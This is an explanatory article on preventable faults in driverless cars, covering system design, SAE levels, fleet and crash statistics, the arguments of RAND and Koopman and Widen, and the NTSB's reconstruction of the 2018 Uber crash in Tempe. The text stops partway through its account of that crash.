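# Preventable faults and early accidents in driverless cars

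## What a driverless car does and where people still help it

A driverless car is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes with no person at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Most driverless cars in service are robotaxis, which passengers hail by phone. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. As of the end of 2026, several companies in the United States and China carry paying passengers in robotaxis.

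*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, names two crashes that were enough to lower public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. To judge whether anyone could have prevented accidents like these, readers need to know what the software does and how much people still do around it.

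### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph down a street lined with parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. In the older, modular design, a chain of separate programs handles this, and the whole chain runs several times a second.

The perception program turns raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and confidence level. It also locates the car on a detailed map. The prediction program then gives each object several possible paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. A pedestrian, for example, may walk on, stop or turn back. The planning program generates candidate paths for the car and scores them for collision risk, traffic law and comfort. With a pedestrian ahead, braking hard in the lane scores better than swerving into oncoming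 traffic. A final program converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle.

A delay anywhere in the chain increases the distance a car needs to stop. That distance is vt + v²/2a metres, where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car stops in 6.7 + 12.8 = 19.5 metres, and the pedestrian is unhurt. If the perception program takes one second longer because it first classifies the shape as a blowing bag, the car travels 20 metres before it brakes and hits the pedestrian at about 24 mph, even though no part has broken.

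The newer alternative is a single neural network trained end to end, which turns sensor readings into a path or driving commands with no hand-designed stages between. Engineers train it largely on recordings of human driving. Supporters argue that an object list discards useful detail, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, and that nobody could write down all the small courtesies of traffic as rules. However, faults are harder to find and fix in an end-to-end network. Investigators can check a modular system's logs to see whether and when a pedestrian was on the object list, but a pure end-to-end network keeps no such list. Engineers also cannot simply add a missing rule. They must change the training and then check that the car's other behaviour has not shifted.

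In practice the two designs overlap. Modular systems use neural networks inside their stages, and a developer can add a separate program that blocks dangerous outputs from an end-to-end network. Training also goes beyond imitation. *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing by the Chinese robotaxi company Pony AI, describes a second phase of training in which the software practises in simulated traffic and improves according to the results. The company tells investors that only this method can overcome the limits of human driving data and deal with rare dangers.

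### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may issue warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both, but the person must keep watching the road at both levels. At Level 3 the system drives alone in certain conditions, but the person must take over on request. Level 4 removes that duty within set places and conditions, and Level 5 would remove it everywhere. Teoh and colleagues describe Level 4 as the highest level that anyone has deployed.

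The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most in fatal crashes. In a Level 2 car, the person behind the wheel is still the driver. If the car runs into a stationary truck, investigators have to explain why neither the software nor the driver braked, and perhaps whether the design encouraged the driver to stop watching. The crash is evidence about how the software and the driver worked together, but it provides little evidence about how the software would perform alone, which nobody designed it to do. In a Level 4 car, no one aboard has to catch the car's mistakes, so an unsafe action by the car is evidence about the ADS and the organisation behind it.

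A Level 2 system may owe much of its clean record to alert drivers, so that record is weak evidence for removing the driver. Developers often put a human supervisor in the driver's seat of Level 4 test cars too. The level refers to what the system is meant to do, so the Uber car of 2018 counts as a Level 4 development vehicle even though a person sat at the wheel. The failure of such a car can involve both the software and the supervision.

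### Where the car may drive, and who helps it

Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it to drive in. Operators often change this domain. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 through 2024 and later began using them. In 2026 the company halted freeway driving for more than two months (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo also stayed out of San Antonio for five months after its cars became stuck on flooded roads, according to *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, UA.News' retelling of a TechCrunch story.

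Shrinking the domain is probably the fastest remedy an operator has, since it requires no new skill from the software. But a person or a system still has to recognize the domain's limits. Freeways are easy to mark on a map, but the map may not show that an underpass has flooded in the past hour.

When an ADS cannot continue safely, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually means a stop. Some risk remains, and how much depends on where the car stops. A car stopped at the kerb may be a nuisance, but one stopped in the middle lane of a fast road puts its passengers at risk of being hit from behind.

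A car that has stopped or is unable to resolve a situation often needs only advice. In remote assistance, a distant person gives that advice while the car controls its own steering and braking. For example, a worker in an operations centre might look through the car's cameras at a lorry blocking the lane and confirm that the car may go round it. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes over a data link. Neither kind of help would have saved the pedestrian in the example above, because the outcome depended on a single second.

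This help is routine in California. The state's Public Utilities Commission collects figures from robotaxi companies, and Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the number of stops grew in proportion to the miles driven. The total does not distinguish dangerous stops from minor ones, such as those caused by a badly parked van.

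Federal crash reports use the same code for remote driving and remote assistance. In the records that Teoh and colleagues studied, every crash with that code came from Cruise, and every crash coded as having no operator came from Waymo. Waymo also employs remote staff, so the code seems to indicate which company was involved more reliably than what kind of help the car had.

Other people work further from the driving, but they can also cause or prevent failures. Technicians clean and calibrate sensors, mapmakers record changed streets, and support staff talk to passengers.

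### Who runs driverless cars at the end of 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cited a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Waymo had already announced the 500,000 figure in late March, when it served ten cities, according to *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

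The Californian filings give a more exact figure of 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, compared with about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in all of 2024. Driverless miles are those with no human driver in the car. Waymo calls them "rider-only" miles, which is confusing because 47.9% of its Californian miles last quarter had no rider aboard either.

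The size of Tesla's driverless operation is harder to measure. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators in the cars and removed them in January 2026, but people still drive its ride-hailing vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless operation on 17 November, compared with 1,321 for Waymo. Registered cars may not all be carrying passengers, and UA.News puts Tesla's fleets that month at a little over 400 cars in Austin and 24 in Fort Worth. In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes supervised driving. *Robotaxis in den USA* lists about 50 vehicles for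 Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, with paid rides only in Las Vegas.

In China the internet company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, according to a July announcement by Baidu (2026). That is roughly 250,000 a week, half of Waymo's figure. Baidu (2026) published no ride total in its third-quarter results, but reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) for the quarter and a "footprint" of 30 cities by October. That footprint includes places without a driverless service, such as London, where Apollo Go is still testing and began with safety operators aboard.

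Apollo Go had also been out of service in Wuhan, one of its main cities, for part of the year. More than 100 of its cars stalled on the streets there on 31 March, and the government stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Licensing had resumed in some cities by July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported. In August, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that Apollo Go was operating again in three Wuhan districts.

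Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* puts the service area of WeRide, another large Chinese operator, at more than 1,000 square kilometres but does not give its fleet size.

### Crash reports and recalls

Much of the public evidence about American driverless cars comes from the Standing General Order issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A crash involving a Level 4 system falls under the order if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the data include crashes in which the system switched off just before the collision.

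NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, and the order covered almost any physical contact until the agency raised the threshold in 2025. In one report, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Companies also filed updates and duplicates. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 after removing, among others, those that happened off public roads or under manual driving. They judged 22% of the 736 to be definitely or possibly police-reportable, meaning serious enough that an ordinary driver would be expected to tell the police. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of danger, especially without the distance driven, which no national rule requires companies to disclose, though Waymo does so voluntarily.

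In a software recall, a company formally remedies a safety defect by changing the code in every affected vehicle. The cars usually receive the new code over a wireless link or at their depot. It counts as a recall because the law requires the company to tell NHTSA what the defect is, which vehicles have it and how they will be fixed. Since every car in a fleet may run the same program, a fault can be present in thousands of cars at once and be removed from all of them with one correction.

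### What counts as preventable

Preventable misbehaviour is an unsafe action that the developer or operator could have avoided with the knowledge and means available at the time. One can test for it by checking whether the hazard was known or foreseeable, whether a remedy was available, and who could have applied it.

In one invented case, a driverless car enters a flooded underpass. The hazard was foreseeable even if no ADS had ever encountered a flood, because human drivers have long drowned in them. The operator could have prevented the event by closing low-lying streets to its fleet when forecasters warned of heavy rain. In a second invented case, a speeding driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi that had no time to move clear. That hazard is just as familiar, but the robotaxi's developer had no way to prevent the crash.

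The definition includes "at the time" to guard against hindsight, because after an accident nearly every cause looks obvious. Good evidence of foresight dates from before the crash, such as an earlier near miss, an engineer's warning or a recall for the same fault. A remedy should count as "available" only if it would not have created a worse danger. For example, a car made to brake for every uncertain shape will stop for shadows and risk being hit from behind. A company can fail this test of preventability without having broken any law, because courts apply their own standards of fault.

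Faults differ in where they arise, and the table sorts them into five classes. The examples are invented.

| Class | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken component | A part no longer works as built | A corroded cable cuts off the lidar on the car's left side |
| Performance insufficiency | Every part works, but the design cannot handle the situation | The perception program misses a person in dark clothes lying on the road |
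| Missing or wrong rule | The software identifies the situation correctly but has no instruction for it, or a mistaken one | The car recognises a stop sign in a road worker's hand, but its rules cover only fixed signs |
| Operational error | Someone running the service makes a mistake | A technician returns a car to the road without recalibrating a camera |
| Organisational failure | Management, staffing or procedures allow a known hazard to persist | Test drivers report late braking for weeks, and nobody has the authority to ground the fleet |

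One accident can belong to more than one class. The slow perception program in the car that hit the pedestrian at 24 mph is a performance insufficiency. If engineers logged the same delay in testing and managers opened the service anyway, the accident is also an organisational failure, and the managers rather than the engineers could have applied the remedy.

A company's safety case is a good place to look for that answer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If it includes the claim that the car responds to a pedestrian within half a second, someone at the company was responsible for checking that figure before the car went on the road.

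## Why serious accidents were expected early

Developers have to write a safety case before anyone knows how often their cars will kill. Some researchers expected a serious accident to supply part of the answer early on. Their reasons, gathered into one argument, are these:

1. A car is heavy and fast enough to kill.
2. It drives among people who never agreed to take part and cannot easily keep away from it.
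3. A fatal mistake can take a second, and nobody aboard has the job of correcting it.
4. The car's perception software learns from examples, and it can fail on things that were rare or missing among them.
5. Companies racing each other to market have a reason to launch before they have found those failures.
6. Every car in a fleet may run the same program, so all of them share its flaws.

If all this is true, driverless cars are likely to cause serious accidents early in their history. A bolder version of the argument is that they will also do so before other kinds of AI do.

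Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, asked a US Senate committee in 2016 to regulate artificial intelligence in vehicles. She later served as a safety adviser at NHTSA and then wrote *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* for IEEE Spectrum. The article discusses the technology's power to kill, failures that nobody can predict from the training data, and companies that will cut corners unless regulators stop them. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) is a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Its list of factors that make AI accidents more likely or worse includes competitive pressure, systems too fast for human intervention, and single models running in many places at once.

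The claim that driverless cars would have serious accidents before other machines goes further than either work. Arnold and Toner imagine disasters in power grids, chemical plants and missile defence as well as in taxis.

### Which premises carry the weight

Any reason to expect driverless cars to drive badly has to come from their learned software and the haste of the companies that release it. Cars are heavy, fast and surrounded by strangers, which makes any bad driver dangerous, including a tired teenager, but doesn't make a driverless car more likely to drive badly.

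The main weakness of learned software, which Arnold and Toner call "distributional shift", is that it tends to malfunction when its inputs differ, even subtly, from those in its training. Cummings gives the example of a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct lidar readings.

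Testing catches common failures much more easily than rare ones. Suppose a car encounters a confusing object once in every 10 million miles. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, and over that distance there is an 88% chance of never encountering the object. Waymo's fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would encounter the object about 20 times a year. A fault can therefore stay hidden through years of careful testing and show up soon after the fleet grows.

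In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, a company teaches its driverless taxis to brake when they recognise a human face close to the windscreen. Engineers test the feature only against the danger they have in mind, by stepping in front of moving taxis on the test range. The taxis stop, and the company sends the update to every taxi it runs. Buses in several cities are carrying advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face, and the taxis brake sharply beside them, causing thousands of collisions. The scenario has a basis in a real case from 2018, when a face in a bus advertisement fooled a Chinese recognition system.

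The premise about commercial pressure is weaker than the one about learning. Arnold and Toner support it with the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with an Airbus model and which crashed twice. But a robotaxi company also has a strong commercial reason to avoid a death, because a single crash can end its business, as happened to Cruise. Competition probably makes companies hurry most when they are short of money or behind a rival, so the premise is better checked for each company than assumed.

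The premise about speed also needs qualification for cars. A trading program can act thousands of times before a person notices, but an alert driver can often brake in time to correct a car. The main problem in a driverless car is that nobody is in a position to do so. A supervisor in the driver's seat restores some protection, but Arnold and Toner point out that even well-trained people stop paying close attention to a system that usually works.

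### Were cars first?

The claim that cars came first is not literally true. In 1979 an industrial robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. In 2012 a faulty trading program lost the brokerage firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Nobody died, but the harm was serious and happened too fast for any supervisor to keep up. The two 737 MAX crashes came later, in October 2018 and March 2019, some months after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They killed 346 people after flight-control software, acting on faulty sensor readings, pushed the aircraft's noses down. As Arnold and Toner note, the aircraft did not use machine learning, so the crashes show that software can kill on a large scale without it.

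The narrower claim that the Tempe crash differed from these earlier accidents holds up better. The factory robot worked among employees on a private site, and the trading program could only lose money. The Tempe car ran partly on learned perception, on a public street, and killed someone who had no connection with the company. Learned software had probably already done serious harm in less visible ways, though. Arnold and Toner cite wrongful arrests after false matches by facial recognition, and social media algorithms that spread content contributing to violence. In those cases, the harm also depended on other people's decisions. The software's role is easier to see in a car crash, because the chain of causes is much shorter and there is often a log of what the software did.

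Cummings counts at least 25 deaths linked to "automotive AI" in the United States since 2016, but that figure includes deaths involving driver-assistance systems, so it is a poor measure of how often driverless cars cause deaths.

### One flaw in every car

Human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another. If one misreads a junction in Phoenix, a driver in Atlanta is no more likely to misread one. Cars that run the same program are prone to the same mistakes, a pattern engineers call correlated or common-cause failure.

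A hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, would average one failure a day whether the failures were independent or perfectly correlated. If they were independent, the fleet would have more than five failures on only about one day in 1,700. If they were perfectly correlated, all 4,000 cars would fail on the same day about once every 11 years on average, with no failures in between. Someone who watched the fleet for five years in the second case would have about a 63% chance of seeing no failures.

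Real fleets fall somewhere in between. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists several events that could affect hundreds of cars at once, including a defective software update, an overloaded mobile network and a power cut that disables traffic signals. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that a shared program also lets the whole fleet learn from one car's mistake. But they worry that safety forecasts usually assume independent failures, when one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

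A company can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few cars first, so that a defect in the code shows up before the rest are updated. This helps much less with a city-wide power cut, which affects every car whichever software version it is running.

### What test miles can prove

*To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, pointed out that crashes are too rare for anyone to answer all these fears by driving the cars until they have built up a safety record. A year later, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving that would take.

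Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a true rate of r per mile, and that the deaths are independent of one another. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). A dangerous fleet may simply be lucky, so the question is how high a rate is still believable after a clean record. By the usual convention, a rate stops being believable when it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is therefore

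r = 3/n.

In 2013, the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, at a time when Google had 55 test cars.

Even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily have a death within 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none. That chance would be 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe.

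Once deaths do occur, the fleet's count has to be lower than the human count by more than luck would explain. This takes far more driving, because the random scatter in a count of deaths is roughly the square root of the count. Take a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers. Over 500 million miles, human driving would lead to about 5.5 deaths and the fleet's driving to about 4.4. The gap is about one death, and the scatter is about two, so the improvement is lost in the noise. Over 5 billion miles the expected counts are about 54 and 43. The gap of 11 is now 1.645 times the scatter, which is what a one-sided test at 95% confidence requires. In general the distance is

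n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²,

where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. As the two rates approach each other, H − λ shrinks towards zero and the distance grows without limit.

A test of five billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock estimate that an 80% chance would require about 11 billion miles, which would take their fleet of 100 cars 518 years to drive. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same chance would require 215 billion miles.

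Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Showing a 20% improvement on the human rate of reported injuries would still take 161 million miles. A test programme in 2016 could not drive nearly that far, but a large commercial fleet can.

A company therefore could not rule out a high death rate by test driving before it launched, and if the rate were high, deaths on public roads might be the first clear sign. This does not show that driverless cars would be dangerous. Kalra and Paddock wanted developers to add simulation, tests of specific situations and pilot schemes, and regulators to write rules that would change as evidence came in. They warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

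### The same sum in 2026

Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, and the human benchmark has changed only a little. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, gives a higher figure of 1.12 for the same six months in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

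| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, used by Kalra and Paddock | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million |
| 2025, NHTSA | 1.10 | 272 million | 431 million |
| First half of 2026, NHTSA figure in Potter | 1.02 | 294 million | 465 million |
| First half of 2026, NSC | 1.12 | 267 million | 424 million |

With no deaths, Waymo's distance would be enough to match the National Safety Council's rate, but about a million miles short for NHTSA's 2025 rate and 22 million miles short for its latest one. The result is weak because it depends on which agency's count is used.

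The formula no longer applies, because it requires a record with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal data include a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another vehicle then hit the rider. If that death counts, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n, the value of r at which there would be a 5% chance of one death or fewer. Over 271.3 million miles this gives 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The last column of the table shows the distance needed to bring the bound back down to the human rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo could cover that distance in under a year, but each further death would increase the distance needed.

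This method cannot yet rule out the possibility that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but the high bound does not show that they are. The method also ignores fault, and the national rate is a poor match for Waymo's driving. The national rate includes freeways, country roads and snow, while Waymo's analysis covers surface streets in five urban areas, and Waymo advises against using a national average. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest, and that a company accumulates its miles over many software versions, so the older miles were driven by software no longer in use.

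Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its reporting. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes alone. For injuries of any severity, which are far more common, it reports a rate 82% below its human benchmark. The driving that Kalra and Paddock thought impossible before launch has taken place after launch, and so far it has provided much better evidence about injuries than about deaths.

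### The cost of waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents the case against regulators holding back driverless cars until they are nearly perfect, even if nobody can prove the cars safe in advance. It is based on a study by Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the 2016 report, and David Groves.

Kalra and Groves compared two policies. One lets the public buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In one early-release scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, are 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the delayed scenario, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and reach the same share of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the short term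 in most of the 500 scenarios they ran, and RAND's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found no condition in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term.

The argument is strong against a demand for perfection, because every year of delay leaves more of the driving to people, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. But the model's results depend heavily on the user's inputs. RAND states that the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. Kalra and Groves argue that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulation and small pilot fleets, fewer people would die because of the delay.

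A bigger difficulty is that a regulator who wanted to admit cars once they were 10% better than human drivers would have to know that they had reached that level. By Kalra's own 2016 formula, cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% improvement in deaths. Nobody could therefore confirm that the cars had met the threshold when the decision was made, and a car that seems 10% better than a human driver could in fact be worse. Kalra acknowledged the problem, asking how anyone would know that the cars had reached a given level before they were in wide use.

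Kalra also thought that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and concluded that the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

RAND's case also relies on the statistic that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. Cummings objects that NHTSA, the source of a 94% version of this figure, described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain of causes, which can also include poor lighting and bad road design. Cummings also argues that software moves human error from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it. These objections weaken any claim that removing drivers would prevent nine in ten crashes, although RAND's scenarios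 require only a lower death rate, whatever the cause.

### Average safety and negligent driving

Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. In their main example, a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing. A human driver who did this would probably be charged with negligent homicide, and 40 years of perfect driving would be no defence. Even saving 1,000 lives, they argue, does not excuse a homicide. They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard of care as a human driver, and to make the manufacturer liable if it falls short.

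They also discuss who gets hurt. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. By RAND's measure this would be a large improvement. Few people would accept it, partly because the deaths would have shifted onto children and partly because such a clear pattern would point to a fault that engineers could fix. Testing on public roads raises a milder form of the same problem, since today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones.

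An average crash rate can even hide poor driving by the ADS. If a company's cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, they might have fewer crashes than the national fleet even if the ADS drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". Koopman has since argued that company safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down odd failures and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

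A defender of RAND's position could reply that if a ban on every negligent act kept a much safer fleet off the road for five years, people would die in ordinary crashes that the fleet would have prevented, and no court would ever identify the victims. Koopman and Widen admit that avoiding any shift of risk between groups may limit the total benefit.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's model concerns when to allow a fleet on the road, while negligence law concerns who is liable for a particular death. A regulator can admit a fleet because it lowers the number of deaths, and a court can still hold its maker liable when one of the cars runs a red light. The positions do conflict when a company uses its fleet's average safety record to excuse a fault it could have fixed. In that case Koopman and Widen have the better argument, because the company can usually repair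 the fault while keeping the fleet on the road, and the lives saved elsewhere are no reason to leave it unrepaired.

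## What investigators found in the Tempe and San Francisco accidents

Judging whether a company could have fixed a particular fault requires examining a single accident and finding out who knew what beforehand, because an average crash rate doesn't include that information. Investigators have done this in unusual detail for the two accidents that shut down driverless programmes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco.

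The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, spent 20 months investigating the Tempe crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash largely from the car's data. Most of the San Francisco evidence comes from the company, Cruise. In January 2024, Cruise gave the California Public Utilities Commission a report on what it had told officials, written by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired (Cruise, 2024). An attached, partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise had also hired, examines why the car behaved as it did.

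### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was travelling north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph. It was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system (ADS), and a test operator sat in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across the road at a place with no pedestrian crossing. The road was dry and the street lights were on.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. That was ample time to stop. The ADS had no reason to brake, however, because it did not forecast that she would enter the car's path. The NTSB set out how its label and forecast for her changed:

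| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
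| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The ADS predicted an object's path from its past positions and its "goal", meaning what that type of object usually does. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of travelling along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the ADS treated it as stationary.

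Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the ADS changed her label, it disregarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the ADS treated her as stationary again. If the new label lasted, the ADS combined the goal with a very short history and predicted that she would travel up the next lane, parallel to the car.

Uber's automated driving system never labelled the Tempe victim a pedestrian. Even with that label, it might not have predicted her path, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a marked crossing. It could predict such a path from a pedestrian's movement, but only while the label stayed the same.

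Based on the logged speeds, a correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would still have given the car enough room to stop. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the ADS's own braking limits.

### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer to the right of the unknown object. By 1.2 seconds Herzberg had walked too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the ADS registered an emergency.

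Uber's design then held back the brakes for one second, which the company called "action suppression". The delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms by giving the ADS time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began.

With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the ADS could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

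Braking without the one-second delay might not have saved her, because the car would still have hit her at somewhere between 30 and 35 mph. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 43 mph and had about 22 metres left. The ADS could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

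The car could brake harder than the ADS allowed. Tests by the Tempe police imply a stopping distance of about 21 metres from that speed, so full and immediate braking might just have avoided hitting her. Removing the one-second delay would have helped much more if Uber had also relaxed the braking limits.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

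That result probably overstates the feature's performance a little. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the feature's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

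### The operator and the company

With the factory braking off and the ADS's own braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. Her last downward glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five.

The operator told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The streaming records and the tablet's data contradicted her account.

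An attentive driver could probably have prevented the collision. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 74 metres ahead. It needed about two seconds to stop under full braking. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

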